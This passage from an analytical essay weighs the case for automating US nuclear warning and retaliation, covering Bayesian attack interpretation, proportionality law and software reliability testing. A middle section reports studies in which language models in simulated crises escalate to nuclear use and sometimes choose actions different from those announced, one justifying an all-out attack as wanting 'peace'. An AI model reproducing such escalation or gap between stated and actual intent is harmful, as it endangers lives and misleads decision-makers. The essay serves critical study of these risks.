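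A third possibility is that Moscow wants to disrupt American command to help it fight the conventional war. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) warns that non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten command and warning systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An attack on such a system could therefore look like preparation for a nuclear strike even if the attacker planned none.

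The same attack can be interpreted in different ways. In June 2025, Ukraine used 117 drones against airfields deep inside Russia, apparently to destroy bombers that had been launching cruise missiles at Ukraine. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates that 10 to 13 of the disabled bombers could also carry nuclear weapons. From the damage alone, Moscow could have seen an attack on either the aircraft fighting the war or its nuclear forces.

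Some analysts think the target country need not work out the attacker's aim before impact. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) describes a long dispute over how Russia would react if it mistook a small conventional attack for a nuclear one. Optimists say Russia would have no rational reason to respond immediately, because the attack could not threaten its ability to retaliate. Pessimists answer that Russia might expect a much larger attack to follow. In the Offutt case, the optimists' argument is strong if the president and his command links can survive a second wave. Automatic mode would act before the aim became clearer, unless it had instructions to wait.

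### Why more data may not help

Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating beliefs, shows what the radar track adds. For two readings, A (a limited reply) and B (the start of a disarming attack), and new evidence E, it is

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the new evidence. The second compares how likely that evidence is under each reading. Suppose analysts had judged that, if Russia fired at the United States, a limited reply was three times as likely as a disarming attack. One warhead heading for Offutt is equally likely under both readings, so the second fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1, which is a 75 percent chance of a limited reply. A faster computer would reach the same figure sooner, and ten more radars tracking the same warhead would not change it.

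Other evidence could change the odds. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of seeing no more launches in the next ten minutes if the strike is limited, but only 10 percent if it is the start of a disarming attack. If no more launches appear, the odds that the strike is limited rise from 3 to 1 to 27 to 1, or about 96 percent, which favours a limited reply. But ten minutes is most of the flight time of a missile fired from near the American coast.

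Machine learning could look for such evidence before a launch, for instance by detecting missile trucks leaving their bases. These movements too may have several explanations. The Carnegie Endowment observes that a country may change the posture of its forces to prepare an attack, to send a warning or to protect its weapons from an attack it fears.

There are also no records of past nuclear missile attacks with known aims from which a program could learn the starting odds. Its designers would have to supply the odds themselves or train it on simulated attacks. If most single missiles in the simulations were the start of a larger attack, the program would tend to classify a real one the same way, whatever the enemy intended.

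### How doubt accumulates

Suppose that a missile has certainly taken off. Five conclusions in the table remain: that it is part of an attack, who fired it, the attack's size and targets, the warheads it carries, and the attacker's aim. If each is 95 percent likely to be right, given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all five are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

There is therefore a 23 percent chance that the system has made at least one mistake. Not every mistake would change the response, but blaming the wrong country or misreading the attacker's aim could be disastrous.

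Ninety-five percent is also a generous estimate of the chance of judging the attacker's aim correctly. If that chance is 75 percent, as in the Offutt example, and each of the other four conclusions has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that the whole account is right falls to about 61 percent. Even if those four were certain, it would be only 75 percent.

A high confidence score for a launch is no guide to the attacker's aim. According to Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, American crews attach an initial confidence level of "no, medium or high" to a warning. Even if a "high" were justified, the president could not learn from it why the enemy had fired. According to Nazir and Imtiaz in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the false alert that Petrov received in 1983 carried the Soviet system's highest confidence level. If the five missiles had been real,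 he could not have worked out from that score why there were only five.

Linking several programs could hide the accumulated uncertainty. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that errors may spread through connected systems and give leaders false confidence in what they see. If one program passed on the label "disarming attack" without its 25 percent probability, the next program could treat the label as a fact.

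### What a president could add

A defender of automation could reply that a president faces the same gaps, since he sees the same tracks, cannot look inside the warheads either, and takes longer than a computer to work through the data. This is fair, and people have a poor record of judging ambiguous weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, Acton writes, American leaders assumed that two types of Soviet aircraft carried nuclear weapons, although they had little direct evidence. The CIA, meanwhile, judged that all the Soviet coastal cruise missiles in Cuba were conventional, but some had nuclear warheads. A program that showed the president both interpretations of the Offutt strike might be more useful than an adviser who was sure of one.

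However, a president can use evidence that no missile sensor provides. In September 1969, during a border conflict between the Soviet Union and China, Victor Louis, a Soviet writer with known KGB connections, wrote in a London newspaper that Soviet nuclear forces were aimed at Chinese nuclear sites. He added that there were "no noticeable preparations for war" in Moscow. The Carnegie Endowment takes this as a hint that the Soviet alert was meant more to apply pressure than to prepare for an attack. Shanahan says machines cannot replicate this kind of human understanding of context. That may be too strong, since a language model could read the article and suggest the same interpretation. But it would have no record of nuclear attacks to check its judgement against, and an enemy could plant such hints to mislead either the model or a president.

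A president can also ask other governments what happened. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation expects that the State Department would immediately try to contact Russia, China and North Korea after an unexplained launch. The other side might lie or not answer. But if its leader said he had fired one missile and would fire no more, the United States could check this by watching for further launches. The president could offer to hold back in return, which a machine could do only if the president had authorised it beforehand.

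The attacker may not have settled on an aim. *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022) treats the first limited use of nuclear weapons, wider strikes and all-out war as separate decisions. When the missile heads for Offutt, Moscow may still be waiting to see how Washington responds before deciding whether to fire more. A call to Moscow could then influence that decision as well as reveal it. A president with half a minute to decide would have no time to call, so he could do so only if he and his command links could survive long enough.

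## Could it choose a measured response?

Even if a system read an attack correctly, it would still have to choose a fitting response. In the earlier example of 40 warheads, which scenario on the president's list was "closest" depended on whether the program subtracted or divided. Finding the closest scenario gets harder when attacks differ in more than one respect.

### Finding the closest scenario

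Here is the president's invented list again, with equally invented estimates of how many people each attack would kill.

| Scenario | Warheads | Expected deaths | Response on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot over the Pacific | 1 | 0 | Non-nuclear strike on the base that launched it |
| Attack on the leadership | 4 | 500,000 | 4 nuclear strikes on military headquarters |
| Disarming strike | 300 | 3 million | Several hundred nuclear strikes |

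Now five warheads are flying toward warning radars in thinly populated parts of Alaska, where they would kill about 2,000 people. The closest scenario by number of warheads is the attack on the leadership, to which the United States replies with four nuclear strikes. The closest by expected deaths is the warning shot, to which the reply is not nuclear. Both measures are reasonable, because the number of warheads reflects how much force the enemy has used and expected deaths reflect how much harm the attack would do.

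A programmer could combine them:

distance = (difference in warheads) + (difference in deaths) / k

Here k is the number of deaths that counts as much as one warhead. The Alaskan attack's distance from the warning shot is 4 + 2,000/k, and its distance from the attack on the leadership is 1 + 498,000/k. The two are equal when k is about 165,000. If k is lower, the system orders the non-nuclear strike, and if k is higher, it orders four nuclear ones. Choosing k requires a judgment about what matters in an attack, which sensor readings and physics cannot settle. If the president does not make that judgment, whoever writes the program will.

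Testing the system on the president's own scenarios would not reveal a badly chosen k. An attack that exactly matches a listed scenario has a distance of zero from it whatever k is, so every version of the program returns the response he picked. The choice of k affects the response only for attacks he never considered.

A program that looks for the nearest entry will always find one, even when the fit is poor, and it can sometimes score a poor fit as a perfect match. A single warhead exploding high above the United States might kill almost nobody at once, but its electromagnetic pulse could damage electrical grids and communications over a huge area. A formula that counts only warheads and immediate deaths would score this attack the same as the warning shot. Engineers could add electrical damage to the formula, but they can only add the kinds of harm they think of in advance.

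They could also tell the program to report "no match" when every distance exceeds some limit. That would catch many strange attacks, though not the pulse, whose distance from the warning shot is close to zero. When there was no match in automatic mode, the system would have to wait for a human or use a default response that the president chose without knowing what the attack would be.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of what fixed menus leave out. It tested eight large language models by having them choose among set options in nuclear-policy scenarios. When "None of the above" was added to a sample of the crisis questions, the models picked it in 12 of 64 answers. Across the whole test, most of the alternatives the models proposed were close to an existing option, but with conditions or a fallback added. Such conditions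 matter in a nuclear war. "Strike one base, and hold everything else unless more missiles appear" is a different order from "strike one base", and the system could give the first only if the president had put it on the list.

### Necessity and proportionality

International law allows a country to use force in self-defence only if the force is necessary and proportionate. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, asks whether AI could apply these tests. A president in a nuclear war might not feel bound by them, but they separate several judgements that the word "measured" combines.

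Force is necessary if the country has no reasonable alternative for defending itself. Lawyers nearly always presume there is none while an attack is going on. A small attack that has already ended is harder to judge. If the five warheads have hit Alaska and no more are coming, a delayed strike may count as an unlawful reprisal. If they are part of a longer campaign, the country may lawfully use force to prevent the next attack. Whether force is necessary therefore depends partly on what the enemy is expected to do next.

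Lawyers disagree about how to judge whether a response is proportionate. Some compare the damage done by the response with the damage done by the attack. The International Court of Justice seemed to do this in 2003, in a case about American strikes on Iran. A mine had badly damaged one American warship without sinking it or killing anyone, and the court found that destroying two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft was a disproportionate response. Roscini and most scholars prefer to compare the response with what the country needs to do to defend itself. Roscini argues that comparing damage could deny a country its only effective defence.

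The first view would allow a reply roughly similar in size to the Alaskan attack, such as a few strikes on remote military sites. Under the second view, the size of the reply depends on what would stop the enemy. Almost any reply may be excessive if the enemy has finished attacking, but destroying many of its launchers might be proportionate if it is blinding the radars before launching hundreds of missiles.

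Roscini acknowledges that the first view, which most lawyers reject, would be easier to program because it mostly compares quantities. A computer could still help apply the other view by estimating blast damage, civilian deaths and environmental harm. Roscini doubts that it could weigh those harms against the need to stop an attack, because "reasonable" and "excessive" depend on context, and past cases are too few and too varied to learn from.

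In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the court did not rule out their use in self-defence when a state's survival is at stake. Before the system ordered four nuclear strikes in answer to an attack on the leadership, someone would have to decide whether killing the government threatens the country's survival. Roscini also holds that a response must be for defence, not punishment or general deterrence, although some lawyers accept deterrence as a purpose. By Roscini's standard, an entry on the president's list that was meant mainly to deter future aggression would need some other justification.

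The president could decide some of this with lawyers at the peacetime conference, but he could not know in advance what a particular enemy would be about to do, and a stored list provides no way to predict it.

### Language models in simulated crises

A language model can at least make a prediction about how an enemy will react, which is what Peters wants AI to do for military planners. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals, through 21 games and 329 turns.

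On each turn, each model predicted the other's move, announced an intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 options ran from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also gave each action at the nuclear end of the scale a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally turning into a more extreme one, and only the side responsible was told that it was an accident.

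In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for military targets. No model ever made any of the eight available concessions, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model took was to pull its forces back to where they had started, which made up about 7 percent of choices. The other side de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes.

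GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. This is worrying for a system meant to act when time is short, but the deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to compute its answer. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. In one scenario, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

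The scoring also favoured escalation. A model that made concessions while its opponent pressed on would lose territory, and the models could see the results of earlier turns. The 95 percent figure therefore suggests that the models' usual restraint can disappear when the situation rewards force, but it is a poor estimate of how often such models would recommend nuclear use in general.

In one game, GPT-5.2 faced defeat by Gemini as a deadline approached and chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". According to Payne's main text, the accident rule then turned these into an all-out attack on the enemy's capital and cities, but in some footnotes Payne treats all-out war as the model's own choice. In either case, Gemini's side would have seen only the all-out attack, not what GPT-5.2 had intended.

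The models often predicted each other well. Claude's forecasts came within 50 points of the opponent's move 66 percent of the time, on a scale that ran to 1,000. But in two of the deadline games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of holding back just before GPT-5.2's side launched an all-out attack. A president who relied on such forecasts could be misled on the day of an attack, even after weeks of accurate predictions. The models in Payne's study were also predicting other language models, which may be easier or harder than predicting a human leader.

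Jensen and colleagues found far less nuclear use when they asked models single questions. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording. They put each version to the eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, but they chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent.

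Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices for the two sides together. If every choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, the share of games with at least one would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 percent

That is still only half of what Payne found. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models does not fully explain the rest either. The scoring and the pressure of an opponent who keeps escalating probably explain much of it.

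The models' answers to the benchmark were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that allows random variation. Engineers could turn that setting down, but more consistent answers would not necessarily be more cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

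Details that should matter little can also change the answer. Adding two sentences, one calling the threat existential and the other raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option, increased the share of nuclear choices by 8 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. The models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, but this difference may be sensible because the two countries have different nuclear policies.

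These results extend work from 2024 on older models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models act for invented nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most produced rare cases of violent or nuclear action. GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions, produced this explanation for one full nuclear attack: "I just want to have peace in the world."

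*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' answers. That is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting leaders, because a response that seems measured to one leader may provoke another.

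None of these studies tested a system that an armed force would use. Such a system would have its own data, instructions and limits, and Jensen and colleagues say that anyone who fields one should evaluate it separately. Their benchmark also has no correct answers and no human results for comparison. Games may also exaggerate escalation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by the scholar John Emery that abstract, computer-assisted war games make nuclear use more likely because they hide its moral consequences. The simulations can reveal ways a model fails, but they cannot show how often a different system would fail in a real crisis. They also have little bearing on Lowther and McGiffin's list, which would not need a language model to choose the response.

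### Can anyone keep a nuclear war limited?

A measured nuclear response makes sense only if it can stop a war from growing. The Australian strategist Desmond Ball doubted that it could in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981), mainly for practical reasons. Command posts, radars and communication links are fewer and more fragile than the weapons they support. Even limited strikes would damage them, so leaders would soon lose the ability to see what was happening, direct their forces precisely or negotiate an end to the war.

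Ball's argument partly supports and partly weakens the case for automation. If leaders would lose control early, a well-chosen first reply becomes more valuable, because it may be the last they can choose with care. But Lowther and McGiffin's peacetime conference deals with possible first strikes, and the president would also have to plan for the enemy's answer to his reply, and for the answer after that, when the system's sensors might already be damaged.

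In June 1983 the Pentagon ran a war game called Proud Prophet, in which Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General John Vessey, secretly took part. According to the strategist Paul Bracken, the American side used limited nuclear strikes to persuade the Soviet side to stop, and the Soviet side answered with a massive attack. About half a billion people died in the simulated war. However, Americans played the Soviet leaders, and one game cannot show what real Soviet leaders would have done.

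Defenders of limited options repeat an old objection to massive retaliation, that it leaves a president no good answer to a small attack. Elbridge Colby, a former Pentagon official, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2018 that the United States had to prepare for limited nuclear war in order to deter one. In its Nuclear Posture Review the same year, the Trump administration argued that more flexible options, including low-yield weapons, would "raise the nuclear threshold" by convincing enemies that they could gain nothing from a limited strike. This claim is mainly about preventing the first strike, so it can be true even if nobody could control what followed.

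Gower (2018), in *The Dangerous Illogic of Twenty-First-Century Deterrence Through Planning for Nuclear Warfighting*, rejects the review's reasoning. Gower, a former Royal Navy officer who worked on British nuclear policy, thinks that limited options make nuclear use easier to contemplate. To control escalation, each side has to understand the other's aims and limits and communicate clearly. Gower finds it implausible that two countries could reach this understanding in a crisis, fail to prevent nuclear use anyway, and then restore the understanding amid panic and damaged communications. He would rely on strategic weapons alone and make clear to an enemy that any nuclear use would bring an "implacable" response. But this has the same weakness as massive retaliation, because an enemy may not believe the threat.

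Both sides of this dispute need the enemy to interpret American actions correctly, but a limited reply also requires the enemy to recognise that it is limited while it is happening. The Americans then have to recognise the same about the enemy's response. If each side has an 80 percent chance of interpreting a strike correctly, the chance that four strikes are all interpreted correctly is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. On Ball's account, even that is too optimistic, because each strike would make the next one harder to interpret.

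An automated system could reduce the danger by sending a prepared message with its retaliatory strike. The message would name the target and say that the United States would fire no more if the attacks stopped. The enemy's leader would then have to decide whether to believe it before the American missiles landed.

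## Could its reliability be shown before it is needed?

On the earlier estimates, an alarm would be 99 percent likely to be real only if the system gave no more than one serious false alarm per 100,000 years. That is about one per billion hours, roughly the limit American regulators use for catastrophic failures in airliners. A system might be that good, but a president would need grounds to believe it before switching the system to automatic, and nobody can test it on a real nuclear attack.

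### What the system could learn from

No sensor has ever recorded a large nuclear attack. The real data come from missile tests, space launches and conventional missile strikes, such as those between India and Pakistan in 2025. Engineers could use these data to check how often the system mistakes other launches for a nuclear attack, but not whether it would recognise 300 warheads heading for the silos.

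This would require simulations. Intelligence analysts would estimate how an enemy's missiles fly and how its commanders would fire them, and programmers would turn these estimates into simulated satellite and radar data. In a 2025 chapter for CSIS, a Washington think tank, MIT robotics researcher Andrew Fishberg warns that a program trained this way may learn quirks of the simulator instead of patterns in the world. If the missiles in every simulated attack took off at regular intervals, the program might treat regular spacing as the mark of an attack and miss a real one with irregular launches.

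Testing on simulated attacks has the same weakness. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) points out that people can recognise a bad output only if they have some truth to compare it with. In a simulated attack, the programmers decide who fired, at what and why. A perfect score would show that the system's outputs match the programmers' assumptions about the enemy, which may be wrong.

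### An unfamiliar missile

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. For example, engineers might train a neural network on ten types of missile and on civilian space rockets. An enemy might then fire a new missile whose engine burns for half as long and gives off less heat.

The network has no category for this missile. Many networks give each category a score, and the scores must add up to 100 percent. The new missile might therefore score 95 percent as a space rocket because it resembles the ten known missiles even less. The system would then give no warning during an attack. A new space rocket that accelerated like a missile could cause a false alarm.

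Ordinary testing would not reveal this problem, because engineers usually test a network on recordings set aside from the same collection, which would contain the same ten types of missile. They could do better by training the network on nine types and checking whether it recognises the tenth, leaving out a different type each time.

Suppose it passes all ten of these tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a formula for how far such a record should persuade someone who started with no opinion. After *n* successes in *n* trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

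(n + 1) / (n + 2)

They apply it to software development methods, but the reasoning also applies here. Ten successes give 11/12, or about 92 percent. Even this figure assumes that the new missile differs from the ten known ones no more than they differ from each other. An enemy who wanted to evade American warning would try to build one that differed more.

Lowther and McGiffin want to automate mainly because of the arrival of hypersonic and stealthy weapons. This is a problem for their argument, because new weapons have made few flights for sensors to record. The system would probably have less data on them than on older weapons.

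### How long a test would take

The false-alarm rate is easier to measure, because engineers can run the system beside the existing crews, with no power to order anything, and count its mistakes. If false alarms happen at random at an average rate *r*, the chance of seeing none during a time *t* is e^(−rt). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *r*, engineers have to run the system until this chance falls to 5 percent:

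e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

The table shows what different periods without a single false alarm would establish.

| Years without a false alarm | What this shows with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 3 false alarms a year |
| 30 | Fewer than 1 in 10 years |
| 300 | Fewer than 1 in 100 years |
| 30,000 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 years |
| 300,000 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 years |

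Even thirty years without a false alarm could not rule out a rate just below one every 10 years. At that rate, nearly every alarm would be false on the earlier estimates.

Engineers have known about this problem for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) discussed computers that control aircraft and reactors, and mentioned the arming of nuclear warheads. They considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If its chance of failure were exactly that, testing one copy would take about 1.1 million years on average to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years. Testing many copies of a warning system would help much less, because they would all watch the same sky and detect the same launches and reflections.

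Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what a person should believe after a clean test. For someone with no prior opinion, the chance that a system which has run for a time t₀ without failing will run for a further time *t* is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 30 clean years, there is an even chance that the next 30 will be clean too. Someone who already strongly trusted the system, for instance because its developers had an excellent record, could be more confident, but little of that confidence would come from the test.

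Finding and fixing faults also becomes slower as a program improves, because the faults that cause frequent errors are found first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

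Each repair can introduce a new fault. Fishberg notes that any change to a system certified by testing in effect restarts the test. A warning system would change often, since the United States launches new satellites and its rivals build new missiles. If engineers retrained it every year, no version would run for longer than a year, so even a perfect record would show only that its false alarm rate was below three a year. Retraining a neural network can change many of its internal settings at once, so the old record may be weaker evidence about the new version than it would be after a small repair to an ordinary program, which leaves most of the system as it was.

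A long peacetime test would also not show how the system behaves in a crisis, which is when the president would switch it to automatic. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. In decades on watch, missile crews have been through only a few weeks of nuclear crisis.

### Testing faster than real time

Engineers can test a computer without waiting for real launches, which is the best answer to these enormous figures. Butler and Finelli accept that a system could be tested to a very high standard if it receives few inputs and tests run much faster than real time. In one of their examples, the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, which cuts the expected time to the first failure in testing from more than a million years to about 16 months.

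The part of a warning system that scans the sky works continuously, so it doesn't qualify. But the part that decides whether a detected launch belongs to an attack might qualify. If it has to judge ten launches a day, one false alarm in 100,000 years is one in 365 million launches, and engineers would need about 1.1 billion simulated launches without a false alarm. If 100 computers each simulated ten launches a second, they could finish in less than two weeks.

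The test would therefore be affordable, but its result would hold only for a world like the simulation. Littlewood and Strigini stress that the test cases must be statistically representative of what the system will meet in use, which means that rare events must appear as often as they do in reality. A cautious engineer could assume that the system fails whenever something happens that the simulation left out:

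false-alarm rate ≤ rate in simulated conditions + rate of conditions left out

Suppose the billion tests show that the first rate is one in 100,000 years, but once in 50 years something happens that nobody thought to simulate. No one could then promise fewer than about one false alarm in 50 years. More simulated launches would reduce only the first rate, which is already tiny. The designers of the 1960 warning radar would have left the moon out of a simulator, and the radar could have passed any number of simulated tests.

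### Several algorithms that must agree

As a safeguard, Lowther and McGiffin propose having several different algorithms perform each function. If two detectors each give a false alarm in one case in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm in one case in a million. Engineers could fairly easily test each detector to one in 1,000, then multiply the two rates to get the one-in-a-million figure.

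But suppose that a tenth of the errors have a cause that affects both detectors, such as a mistake in the training data. The chance that both are wrong together is then

(1/1,000 × 1/10) + (1/1,000 × 9/10)² ≈ 1/10,000

If two detectors each err in one case in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one case in a million. If a shared cause makes both wrong in one case in 10,000, joint errors are about a hundred times more common. Adding a third detector would not help much if the same cause affected it too. With independent errors, all three would be wrong in one case in a billion, but the shared cause would still make all three wrong in one case in 10,000.

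Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The task was close to this one, since each version had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The researchers ran every version on a million inputs, and on average a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. If two such versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in two million inputs. Joint failures were far more common than they would be if failures were independent, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

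Supporters of multi-version programming attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment. The two answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result. Littlewood and Strigini add that using several versions improved reliability in experiments, though by much less than if the versions had failed independently.

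Programs can fail together even if their authors never share a mistake, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that 1 percent of launches are hard to judge, that each of two detectors is wrong on a tenth of these, and that both are always right about the rest. Each detector is then wrong in one case in 1,000. Even if their errors on the hard launches are independent, they are wrong together in

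1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

cases, exactly a tenth of each detector's errors. For a missile warning system, the hard cases might include sunlight on high clouds or a rocket of an unknown type.

#### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Recent studies of language models have found a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on one set of questions and 60 percent on another. Those rates are about double what would be expected by chance, or more. Models from the same developer shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models. A government that picked the most accurate models for its detectors might therefore be picking models that tend to make the same mistakes.

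A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The vote was right on 84.3 percent of them, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If each model were right 75 percent of the time and they erred independently, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which model was right.

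High confidence does not guarantee that models are right either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models on 46 difficult science questions and found six that all of them got wrong. When models from two different companies both erred, they were often confident. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

These models answered exam questions, so the percentages do not apply to missile detectors. A network that reads infrared images and another that reads radar tracks might share far fewer errors than two chatbots. Engineers may also learn to choose dissimilar programs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to predict which pairs of models will fail together. But even dissimilar detectors could share a flaw if they all learned from the same simulated attacks.

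Engineers would also struggle to show that the shared errors were rare enough. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Engineers who tested them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure, and might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. Measuring such rare joint failures takes about as long as testing one extremely reliable system, and the second program was meant to make that long test unnecessary.

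Cheap AI-written software has made N-version programming popular again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with generating many programs from one specification. Using AI removes the old objection that writing several versions costs too much, but the versions could still share errors, especially if the same AI model writes them all.

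### What a proof can establish

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification, which avoids the need for endless tests. Fishberg compares it to bridge building, where engineers calculate from the strength of the steel and the expected traffic that a new bridge will hold, rather than piling trucks on it until it breaks. He writes that researchers can now prove some properties of some machine-learning systems, for example that an automated steering program will always keep three metres from a pedestrian, given stated assumptions about the car and its sensors.

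For an automated response system, engineers could try to prove statements such as these:

- In manual mode, the system never sends an order.
- It never sends a response that is missing from the president's list.
- It never reports an attack unless both satellite and radar data show one.
- Changing a missile's measured brightness by less than 5 percent never changes how the system classifies it.

A proof of the third statement would cover every possible input, including ones that no tester would have tried. Proofs can also make updates easier. If a proof assumes only that a sensor measures temperature to within one degree, engineers who replace the sensor need to check that the new one does too, and can keep the rest of the proof.

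But a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. A Soviet program could have exactly followed the rule "report a launch when a bright point rises above a missile field" and still have reported sunlight as a launch in 1983. A proof also depends on the assumption that the hardware works correctly. In June 1980, the broken chip at NORAD would still have turned zeros into twos even if the software had been flawless.

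A perfect proof reduces the first term in the formula for simulated tests to zero but leaves the second unchanged. Littlewood and Strigini similarly point out that any proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that people can make mistakes in the description as well as in the proof.

Machine learning makes the specification especially hard to write. Engineers use it when they cannot state a rule for telling an attack from everything else, but they would need that rule to prove that the system always recognises an attack. They can prove other useful facts about the system's behaviour, but not that its main judgement is right. Fishberg expects strong proofs mainly for AI that processes sensor readings. He doubts they are possible for AI that summarises intelligence or recommends a strategy, because nobody has a precise definition of a fair summary or a good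 recommendation.

### How other industries accept software they cannot fully test

Airliners are allowed to fly with software that nobody has tested for 100,000 years, but they build up a record of real use. Littlewood and Strigini explain that aviation authorities set no numerical limit for software errors because they had no method of estimating them that they trusted. They ask developers to follow good practice instead. Airlines then fly thousands of aircraft every day, and investigators learn from the failures. The same kind of experience has shown that some complex systems, such as American telephone exchanges, were extremely reliable. A nuclear response system could follow good practice too, but its automatic mode would have no record of real use until it was needed.

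British nuclear regulators instead told safety analysts, in guidelines from the early 1990s, never to assume that critical software fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, however good it seems. If a reactor needs to be safer than that, its designers have to add separate safety mechanisms.

NORAD's command posts discussed 78 possible threats in 1979. At that rate, an automated system that wrongly ordered a response to one in 10,000 such threats would do so about once every 128 years. If a real attack came once every 1,000 years, as assumed earlier, an order to retaliate would have about an 11 percent chance of being a response to a real attack. To do better under the British rule, the United States would need something outside the software that could stop a mistaken order, as people do in the present American system.

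## Does keeping a human in control answer the worry, and what have states promised?

In Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode, the machine recommends a response and the president decides whether to order it. This puts a check outside the software, but the president adds safety only if he rejects mistaken recommendations more often than correct ones. If he approved every recommendation, manual mode would lead to the same mistakes as automatic mode, slightly later.

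The chance that an order from the president answers a real attack is

P = (A × r) / (A × r + F × f)

where A and F are, as before, the yearly numbers of real attacks and serious false alarms, and r and f are the shares of each that he approves. The table keeps the earlier assumptions of one attack per 1,000 years and one serious false alarm per 10 years, and supposes that he approves 90 percent of the recommendations that follow a real attack.

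| Share of false alarms he approves | Mistaken orders | Chance that an order answers a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | One in 11 years | 1% |
| 10% | One in 100 years | 8% |
| 1% | One in 1,000 years | 47% |

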